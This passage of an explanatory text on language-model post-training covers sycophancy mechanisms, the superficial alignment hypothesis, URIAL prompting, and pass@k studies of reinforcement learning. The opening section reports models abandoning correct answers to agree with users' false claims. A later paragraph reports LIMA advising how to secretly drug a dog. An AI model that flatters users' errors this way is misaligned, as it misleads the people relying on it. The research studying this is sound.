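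Even a slight preference of this kind can noticeably change a model's behavior. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer agreement to correction. With β at 0.5, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)², or about 1.5, so the model then agrees 39% of the time.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce this behaviour. They gave three tuned models multiple-choice science questions, first alone and then with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly even when they reordered the options. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 33% of these in response to at least one of the three wrong suggestions. Asking Llama whether it was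 sure changed its answer on 39%, compared with 11% for Mistral 7B and under 1% for Gemma 2 9B, so models of similar size can differ greatly.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues copied parts of a model's internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the correct answer came back. They focused on attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. In Llama's 32 layers, heads in the earlier layers brought in the user's opinion, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved the answer. On questions that the model had always answered sycophantically, replacing the output of four early heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The model therefore still had the information it needed to answer correctly, but the opinion had changed which answer it retrieved.

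They then repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama. Most of the same heads already had the same functions, so post-training did not create the mechanism, but it did strengthen the heads that carry an opinion. The average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads rose from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the tuned one, on a scale where 1 means that copying a head's output fully restores the original answer. The average for the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118.

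The doubling probably overstates the change, because Chen and colleagues chose the ten opinion heads that were strongest after tuning. Across all the early heads, a line fitted to the effects before and after tuning has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third. Chen and colleagues also prompted the tuned model in its chat format but the base model in plain text. "Post-training" here covers everything Meta did to the base model, so the experiment doesn't show that human preferences were responsible.

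Stronger opinion heads don't necessarily make a tuned model easier to mislead overall. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on everyday questions from CommonsenseQA and on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Before each question, they put a claim about the answer and attributed it to a user or a document. The table compares results for the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, averaged over user and document claims.

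| | CommonsenseQA, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer despite a false claim | 34%, 35% | 16%, 42% |
| Adopted a correct claim after a wrong answer | 88%, 90% | 83%, 77% |

On everyday questions, post-training made almost no difference, and the models gave up about two thirds of their correct answers when a false claim contradicted them. The gain in mathematics is large, but human feedback is probably not the main cause. The base models had to choose a letter without showing any working and got only about a third to a half of the problems right, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Qwen3's post-trained models solved 84 to 99% of the problems when they could reason at length before answering. Having just calculated an answer gives a model a good reason to reject a different one. Developers usually train this kind of reasoning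 with verifiable rewards rather than human feedback.

Without such reasoning, tuned models remained easy to sway. Averaged over both tests, Qwen3 8B kept 18% of its correct answers when given a false claim, and Llama 3 8B Instruct kept 25%. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on questions with correct answers, some accompanied by true, false or conflicting claims. This raised the figures to 67% and 59%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a valid correction. Both then did so 65% of the time, down from 92% for Qwen and 86% for Llama.

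## How much of the gain prompting or light tuning recovers

A tuned model may beat its base model only because tuning brought out abilities that the base model already had. Researchers test this by giving the base model a good prompt, or by tuning it on a few examples, and checking how much of the tuned model's lead remains. The share of the gain that the cheaper method recovers is

$$R = \frac{S_{light} - S_{base}}{S_{tuned} - S_{base}}$$

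where $S_{base}$ is the base model's default score, $S_{light}$ is its score with the prompt or light tuning, and $S_{tuned}$ is the fully tuned model's score. In the InstructGPT votes, a prompt recovered roughly half of the gain.

R can be high just because the base model's default score is very low. For example, if a base model scores 5% because it rarely answers in the expected form, 60% with a prompt that fixes the form, and 70% after full tuning, R is 85%. But the prompt may have fixed only the format, in which case the last ten points are the whole improvement in accuracy.

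### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves.

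Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. One of them, Alpaca 65B, was tuned from the same base model as LIMA but on 52,000 examples. Another, OpenAI's DaVinci003, was trained with RLHF.

| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
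| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues stress that LIMA's answers were at least as good as those of GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons. *MetaAI*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that more than half of these cases were ties. It estimates that LIMA would have won only 29% of the comparisons if the crowdworkers had been required to pick a winner each time. The post also criticises the lack of any standard benchmark, though one commenter thought human judgement was more informative than most benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data.

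The comparison with DaVinci003 is the most relevant to RLHF, but it is weak evidence. LIMA's lead of 9 points has a standard error of about 5, so it could be due to chance. The two models also have different base models, and LIMA's, LLaMA, may have been better. Alpaca shared LIMA's base model but had no RLHF either, so LIMA's win over it shows only that 1,000 careful demonstrations can beat 52,000 less careful ones.

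LIMA also depended on human judgements of quality. Zhou and colleagues used only top-ranked Stack Exchange answers that the site's users had scored at least 10, and they chose the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 further prompts. In a separate experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised ChatGPT's rating of the models' answers by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data did not raise the rating further. Human judgements of quality can therefore help a model even if they are used only to choose its demonstrations.

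A test of conversation supports the hypothesis better. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogues, yet the researchers themselves rated 45% of its replies in ten test conversations as excellent. Adding 30 dialogues raised this to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less reliable than the commercial chatbots. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine.

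*MetaAI* gives a theoretical reason why a few examples might leave such failures in place. A base model imitates many kinds of author, and a small set of good answers is consistent with an author who behaves well until something triggers bad behaviour. An author who makes a serious mistake once in a thousand answers would write 1,000 faultless ones 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so LIMA's training set is only weak evidence against such an author. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own answers. A model with the same error rate that answered each of InstructGPT's 31,000 training prompts once would make the mistake about 31 times, and training could penalise it if the reward model scored those answers lower.

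A commenter replied that the superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't imply that light tuning will eliminate every bad answer. The post's author conceded that Zhou and colleagues never define how much tuning is "sufficient". LIMA supports the hypothesis by a loose standard, but a developer who cares about one bad answer in a thousand would need a stricter test.

### Which words tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined token by token how tuning changes a model's output. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a token unshifted if it ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked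 lower.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens from Llama 2 7B Chat were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". When a question called for a dog breed, "Chihuahua" was unshifted, as were most of the details about its size. The two models differed less as the answer went on. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", a base model could fluently write the rest of an answer.

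This is good evidence that the base model already contains most of the facts in the tuned model's answers. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a single token can decide whether an answer is right. If a base model's first choice is "No" and its second is "Yes", a tuned model that correctly outputs "Yes" has reversed the answer, yet the token counts as marginal. The base model also predicts each token from everything the tuned model has written so far. Once an answer begins with a statement that a myth is false, even a model that would have repeated the myth is likely to continue correctly.

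The ranking also doesn't measure changes in reliability. If tuning raises the probability of a correct token from 40% to 90%, the token still counts as unshifted, even though a user who samples at temperature 1 will see far fewer mistakes.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied a similar test to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that had learned to reason at length. At each position they checked whether a smaller model would have chosen the same token. When the smaller model was an ordinary base or chat model, disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response, then rose and stayed near 30%. Disagreement was much lower throughout with a small reasoning model, so the difference in size can't be the main cause. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

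The disputed tokens still looked stylistic. Many were words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" at the start of a sentence. But a model that writes "wait" often goes on to check its work. Li and colleagues had the large reasoning model write the openings of sentences and a weaker model usually complete them. On four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, the pair kept 86 to 100% of the large model's performance. A few words that carry no facts can therefore make a large difference to accuracy, which a count of stylistic tokens does not measure.

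### Matching tuned models with a prompt

If a base model needs only the right opening, a prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example answers. They tested it on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives three of the six scores and the average of all six.

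| Model and method | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question in a simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Vicuna 7B (demonstrations) | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.60 | 4.46 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
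| Mistral 7B Instruct (demonstrations) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, question in a simple template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

By average score, URIAL recovered 91% of the gain from full tuning for Llama 2 7B and 105% for Llama 2 70B. In one case, Mistral 7B prompted with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, while the tuned model, Mistral 7B Instruct, denied that the name had changed.

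Plain examples recovered only 18% of the gain for Llama 2 7B. URIAL did better because it adds instructions and its example answers have an engaging opening, a detailed list and a short summary. The helpfulness score rose, as expected, but so did the score for factual accuracy, from 3.56 to 4.16. The three examples are about renewable energy, a police interrogation and a friend who stole money, so they can't have supplied the missing facts. The longer format may have led the model to give fuller and more careful answers. GPT-4 may also have rated polished answers as more accurate than they were. People agreed with the automatic judgements in 88% of paired comparisons, but they can also overrate the accuracy of polished answers.

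URIAL's prompt also draws partly on RLHF. Lin and colleagues adapted its instructions from Meta's instructions for Llama 2 Chat and modelled its examples on answers from ChatGPT and similar systems. They attribute those systems' frequent use of lists to reward models trained on human feedback. The result shows that a base model can produce such answers when prompted, but human ratings had already helped determine what the prompt should ask for.

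The open models did worse than OpenAI's on mathematics and programming, with or without URIAL. Lin and colleagues accept that these tasks may still require tuning.

### Reasoning needs more than a format

Ratings of general helpfulness may level off long before accuracy does. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues as showing that tuning open models to imitate ChatGPT doesn't always work well, and that factual content depends on a strong base model. This supports the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. It also means a model can pick up ChatGPT's manner without its accuracy, so a high rating after light tuning doesn't prove that the gap has closed.

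Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx measured accuracy directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics problems from GSM8K or questions from SubQA that require several facts. Task-specific training did far better on both tests. LIMA's examples would teach a model the format of a helpful answer, so task-specific training must have improved something besides that format.

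They also varied the number of task examples. A handful was enough for the model to learn the style of the answers, but accuracy in mathematics kept improving with more data, roughly following a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies performance by about the same factor, so the model doesn't stop improving once it has learned the format.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to define "superficial" more exactly. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. Retraining only this layer changes the scores without changing the computation that comes before them. Chen and colleagues call whatever a model can gain this way superficial knowledge. They found that it accounts for a large part of what tuning adds, but that reasoning tasks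 such as GSM8K need changes deeper in the model.

These results show that tuning a model for reasoning takes more than teaching it a new format. Whether they refute the hypothesis depends on what counts as an ability the model already has, which neither paper settles. A base model might need 100,000 examples to reach its best score because the examples teach it arithmetic, or because they slowly make it more consistent at arithmetic it can already do.

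### Measuring the information that tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the question of what a model already has with a measurable one: how much information must someone add to the model to reach a given score? A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at score δ, given a model with parameters θ, is

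$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \left\{ \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \right\}$$

Here P is a computer program that can use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits, so the complexity is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the score. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model.

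No general procedure can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many and recorded the best score at each length. A program's length included the Python script and everything in it, but not the model or standard software libraries. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained examples for fine-tuning the model before answering, and some contained small changes to the model's parameters. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself. A text to which the model gives probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, so predictable text adds very little to the program's length.

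They applied this to the base models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of those bits may have been ordinary code, because the script for the prompting programs takes 3,704 bits without a prompt. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

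Improving on these scores took much more information. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long as the first, and far longer programs did not do substantially better. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and parameter changes at the longest.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these curves to answer the earlier objections. Raghavendra's finding that more examples keep helping doesn't contradict their account, because their definition includes a target score, and the last few points can require a lot of information even if the first 50 require almost none. They also tested Chen's method of retraining only the last layer and found that it needed long programs to reach low scores. Other programs scored much higher on GSM8K with less information, so that method's failure doesn't show that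 reasoning requires a lot of new information.

This version of the hypothesis is clearer, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't specify how short a program must be to count as superficial. They also can't measure how long a program would have to be without the model, so they can't calculate how much of the information the model supplies. For school mathematics problems written in ordinary English, the model presumably supplies most of it.

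A short program can be hard to find. Someone who tries 1,024 prompts and keeps the best needs only 10 bits to record which one it was, but has to score all 1,024 to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program and leave out the search. Human feedback may serve as this kind of search, and if so, RLHF could have done something difficult and valuable even if the complexity is low.

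The 76 kilobytes of information in InstructGPT's rankings is about 140 times as much as in the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The small size of preference data is therefore no reason to doubt that it could greatly improve a model's test scores.

### What full post-training added

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained models with the finished versions their developers released. For SmolLM3, the best score they could reach on GSM8K rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, it rose from 49.6% to 70.5%.

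Post-training also greatly shortened the programs the models needed. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, to reach its best GSM8K score. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for either model. A user can get nearly the best performance from the post-trained model with a short prompt or none.

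The shorter programs fit the view that post-training brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but the higher scores are harder to reconcile with it. Light tuning did not raise SmolLM3's score to 82.8%, and neither did retraining all of its parameters on a large set of mathematics problems. A better method might, since these experiments only show which scores are reachable with a program of a given length. Swapping in the finished model's parameters reaches 82.8% but takes gigabytes, and nobody knows whether a much shorter program could reach the same score.

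Training for the test tasks may explain part of both effects. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. SmolLM3's mix, for example, contained artificial questions derived from GSM8K's training set and instructions built on IFEval's rules. A program that gets the finished model to solve such problems can be very short because the developers have already trained the model on relevant examples. Some of the improvement may also come from "mid-training", a round of next-token training on selected data between pretraining and post-training. Most of the experiments used base models saved before that round.

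Changing how a base model samples can also recover some of the gain. Karan and Du's sampling algorithm is a short program that contains no training examples or human ratings, so any improvement must come from the base model and the extra computation. In later tests, reinforcement learning still did better on hard mathematics problems, so the reward signal seems to have contributed something there that better sampling did not.

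### Separating RLHF from the rest of post-training

Most of these experiments compare a base model with its fully post-trained version, so one can't tell from a high R which stage was superficial. In the token test, Lin and colleagues found about as few shifted tokens in two models tuned only on demonstrations as in Llama 2 7B Chat, which had also had RLHF. Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, which share a base model, also have almost the same average score in the URIAL table, 4.46 and 4.47. Demonstrations alone apparently did as well as demonstrations followed by RLHF, except on safety. But Vicuna's demonstrations were conversations with ChatGPT, so it had learned indirectly from OpenAI's human feedback.

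The order of the stages also matters. In *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra reports that reinforcement learning uses its data more efficiently when it starts from a fine-tuned model. The model already has the right style, so training on the reward can improve its reasoning, and the model incurs a smaller KL penalty because it moves less from its starting point. If RLHF started from a base model, it would change style more. An experiment could then find that a prompt recovers most of the gain from RLHF, even if RLHF would have improved accuracy when applied after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

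In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert quotes Meta's account of Llama 3, which describes preference training as improving accuracy without adding a new ability. On hard reasoning questions, Llama 3 sometimes wrote out the right reasoning but couldn't reliably select it, and training on preference rankings taught it to do so. Lambert dislikes a similar explanation of PPO because it attributes too much agency to a calculation. Put without that agency, training on the rankings raised the probability of right answers the model could already produce.

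Comparing checkpoints from just before and after preference training could also show how much of the gain comes from elicitation. Suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 50% by default and 56% with the best short prompt, while the preference-trained version scores 57% by default and 60% with its own best prompt. The prompt recovers 86% of the seven-point gain in default performance, but the preference-trained version keeps a four-point lead when both have good prompts. That lead would be the best estimate of what elicitation with a short prompt can't explain, and repeating the comparison with longer programs would show whether it disappears. Olmo 3's developers have released several post-trained checkpoints, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested only the final one, which had also been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

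## Repeated sampling as a test for new abilities

Letting a base model try a problem many times can show what it is able to do, as light tuning can. Suppose the base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, and a tuned version solves it in 16 out of 20. Tuning has made the model much more reliable, but the base model could already find the answer. If the base model still failed after thousands of attempts, the tuned model's success would be better evidence of a new ability. Researchers use this reasoning to study whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only "sharpens" a model, making answers it could already give more probable.

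### How pass@k works

The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

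The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would all be wrong. For example, if two of 64 answers are correct, the estimate of pass@16 is 44%.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is about 96%. After tuning, the model solves the first problem 80% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@64 is 50%. The base model overtakes the tuned model at 14 attempts. The tuned model is therefore better for a user who can submit only one answer, and the base model is better for a user with an automatic checker and time for 64 attempts.

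If training followed the reweighting formula exactly, rewarding correct answers could never lower their probability on any problem, so pass@k could never fall. But a real model uses the same parameters for both problems. If the first needs algebra, the second needs a search through cases, and most of the training problems reward algebra, the model may learn to use algebra on every problem and become less likely to solve the second.

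### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained directly from them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings.

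The tuned models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its tuned version when both had 128 attempts. One tuned model started nearly 30 points ahead on a hard competition test and still eventually fell behind. Results were similar on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some instruction tuning.

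The same thing happened during a single training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. In another comparison, there were more problems that the tuned model solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it never solved.

A tuned model's answers vary less, which could explain the crossing by itself. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a small KL penalty hardly changed pass@1 and lowered pass@128 substantially, which is surprising because in theory the penalty preserves variety.

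Training also fell far short of perfect sharpening. A perfectly sharpened model would solve in one attempt every problem its base model could solve in 256 attempts. With each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the tuned model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

By contrast, fine-tuning on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k well above the base model's at every k. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model methods it would rarely or never find by itself, if whoever writes them knows those methods.

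Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar crossing for Qwen3-14B. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 points, but pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma took this as a reason to cancel a longer run. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 was a drop from 20 solved problems to 19. The tuned model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, which is slightly better evidence against new abilities. Even so, if training had made one in ten such problems solvable, a sample of ten would contain no newly solvable problems 35% of the time.

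Verma also measured which tokens the training had affected, using 2,048 tokens of the starting model's own mathematical writing. The half of the tokens that the model had been least certain about accounted for 99.8% of the total change in log-probability, and the top 5% accounted for about half. Sharpening should produce this pattern, since it makes one option more probable where the model had been uncertain between several. But the pattern is partly a result of the method, because the text consisted of the model's most probable tokens, and a probability that is already 99% can't rise much further.

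### Lucky guesses

The main objection to pass@k is that a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested newly pretrained models on a simple question with three possible answers. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the second three was born. Even models with 8 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing once the prompt also contained some background text. Yet 16 random guesses among three answers include the right one 99.8% of the time, so a model with no ability at this task would have a nearly perfect pass@16.

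Mathematics problems are harder to guess, but a model given enough attempts can still get some right by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Lucky guesses also help the base model more than the tuned model, because the base model's answers vary more and a tuned model that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts.

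Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them, and the tuned model on 23. On AIME 2024, the base model produced valid reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the tuned model for four of six. Correct answers in programming are less likely to be luck, since a program has to pass every test, and there too the base model overtook the tuned model as the number of attempts grew.

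These checks show that base models can reach rare correct answers through valid reasoning. The checks are too small to show that the base model solves more problems this way than the tuned one, because the two models differed by a single problem on each test. A fairer version of pass@k would count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, but someone would have to grade thousands of solutions.

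Even without lucky guesses, the result depends on the choice of k. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem, and no ability would count as new. At a realistic k, sharpening can look like a new ability. If tuning raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.5% to 5% per attempt, pass@64 rises from 27% to 96%, although tuning only made an existing answer more probable. A rise in pass@k at a large k therefore shows that training made rare solutions likely enough to appear within k attempts, but not that the model couldn't produce them before.

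### Cases where reinforcement learning raised pass@k

Some studies from 2026 found gains at every number of attempts they tested. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that the results depended on the starting point. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they tried reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

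On GSM8K, reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%, though some runs at that stage failed. When fine-tuning came first, as is usual, it raised both measures, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so the model had little left to discover during reinforcement learning.

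In their results, however, both routes ended with about the same pass@32 after 10 billion tokens of pretraining. Reinforcement learning appears to add new abilities when it is used alone, but only to sharpen existing ones when fine-tuning has already produced most of the gain. A researcher who measures only the last stage could conclude that reinforcement learning adds nothing, although it could have produced most of the gain without fine-tuning.

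More varied demonstrations also helped. With about 23 solutions to each problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. But fine-tuning lowered average scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that can use tools over several steps. The agent could search a small set of documents before answering. Some questions required two searches in order. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, the agent had to find the director first. The paper's measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. If T is too small for both searches, extra attempts can't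 make up for it.

One study trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on the same 200 problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other on expert demonstrations. On 100 two-step questions with one attempt each, the reinforcement learning agent scored 33.5%, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%. With 64 attempts, it scored 81%, compared with 77% for the starting model and 73% for the agent trained on demonstrations.

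The reinforcement learning agent's gain over the starting model could be chance. It solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved, and six coin tosses come out at least that uneven 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were outside its training, it solved three that the starting model missed and missed three that the starting model solved. The difference between the two trained agents is more convincing, because the reinforcement learning agent solved nine questions that the agent trained on demonstrations missed, and the reverse happened only once. Training on demonstrations also reduced the variety of searches. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches, compared with 46 for the reinforcement learning agent and 15 for the agent trained on demonstrations.

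Zhai and colleagues call their result an expansion of what the agent can do, but they explain it as a shift of probability towards search strategies the starting model already had. Both descriptions can be true only because the test stops at 64 attempts.

*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on training agents to search large document collections, shows much larger gains. The researchers started from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that could already work as an agent. They trained one version to write biomedical reports from many sources. Each of these reports receives a score, so they used max@k, the best score in k attempts. After three rounds of training, the agent's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16.

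Another version practised finding a person or thing that fits several clues. Of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least once. The researchers had left these questions out of training, so the agent couldn't have memorised their answers. But some of this improvement would have appeared without training. A model that solves a question 2% of the time fails 16 attempts in a row 72% of the time, and a fresh set of 16 would include a success 28% of the time. The max@k result doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on selecting questions that the starting model failed.

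The table compares the studies. The last column gives the result at the largest number of attempts.

| Study | Starting model | Task | Most attempts | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Base models | Mathematics | 128 to 1,024 | Worse |
| Verma | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 64 | One fewer of 30 problems |
| Bansal and colleagues | Pretraining checkpoints | School mathematics | 32 | Better |
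| Bansal and colleagues | The same, after fine-tuning | School mathematics | 32 | Slightly worse |
| Zhai and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model | Two-step searches | 64 | Four more of 100 questions |
| *KARL* | Post-trained agent | Biomedical reports | 16 | Much better |

The starting point can't explain all of these differences, because Yue and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models and found sharpening. One possible reason is that the Qwen2.5 base models learned to answer questions during pretraining, as Liu and colleagues suspected, and so behave more like fine-tuned models. Another possible reason is that some studies allowed too few attempts. The base models in the 2025 study often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained models, so a study that stops at 16 or 32 could miss this.

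The result probably also depends on the task. A mathematics problem needs no information from outside the model, and a strong base model's pretraining data may already contain most of the useful approaches. A long search can fail at any of many steps, so small improvements at each step compound. If an agent gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the search about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about 11% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a practically impossible task feasible without teaching the agent any new steps.

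Finally, the model must already succeed sometimes for reinforcement learning to improve it. Bansal and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining considerably increased the gain from reinforcement learning, but making the model four times as large did not. Allen-Zhu likewise thinks that skills missing after pretraining can be hard to add later, and recommends including examples of reasoning from an early stage.

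### Rewarding rare successes

The loss at large k may come from what researchers ask the training to maximise. When a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, the average reward is simply pass@1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of the success rate instead, which one can write as

$$\log p = -\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^j}{j}$$

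The chance of failing j times in a row is $(1-p)^j$, so each term falls as pass@j rises. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The full sum also rewards pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with decreasing weight.

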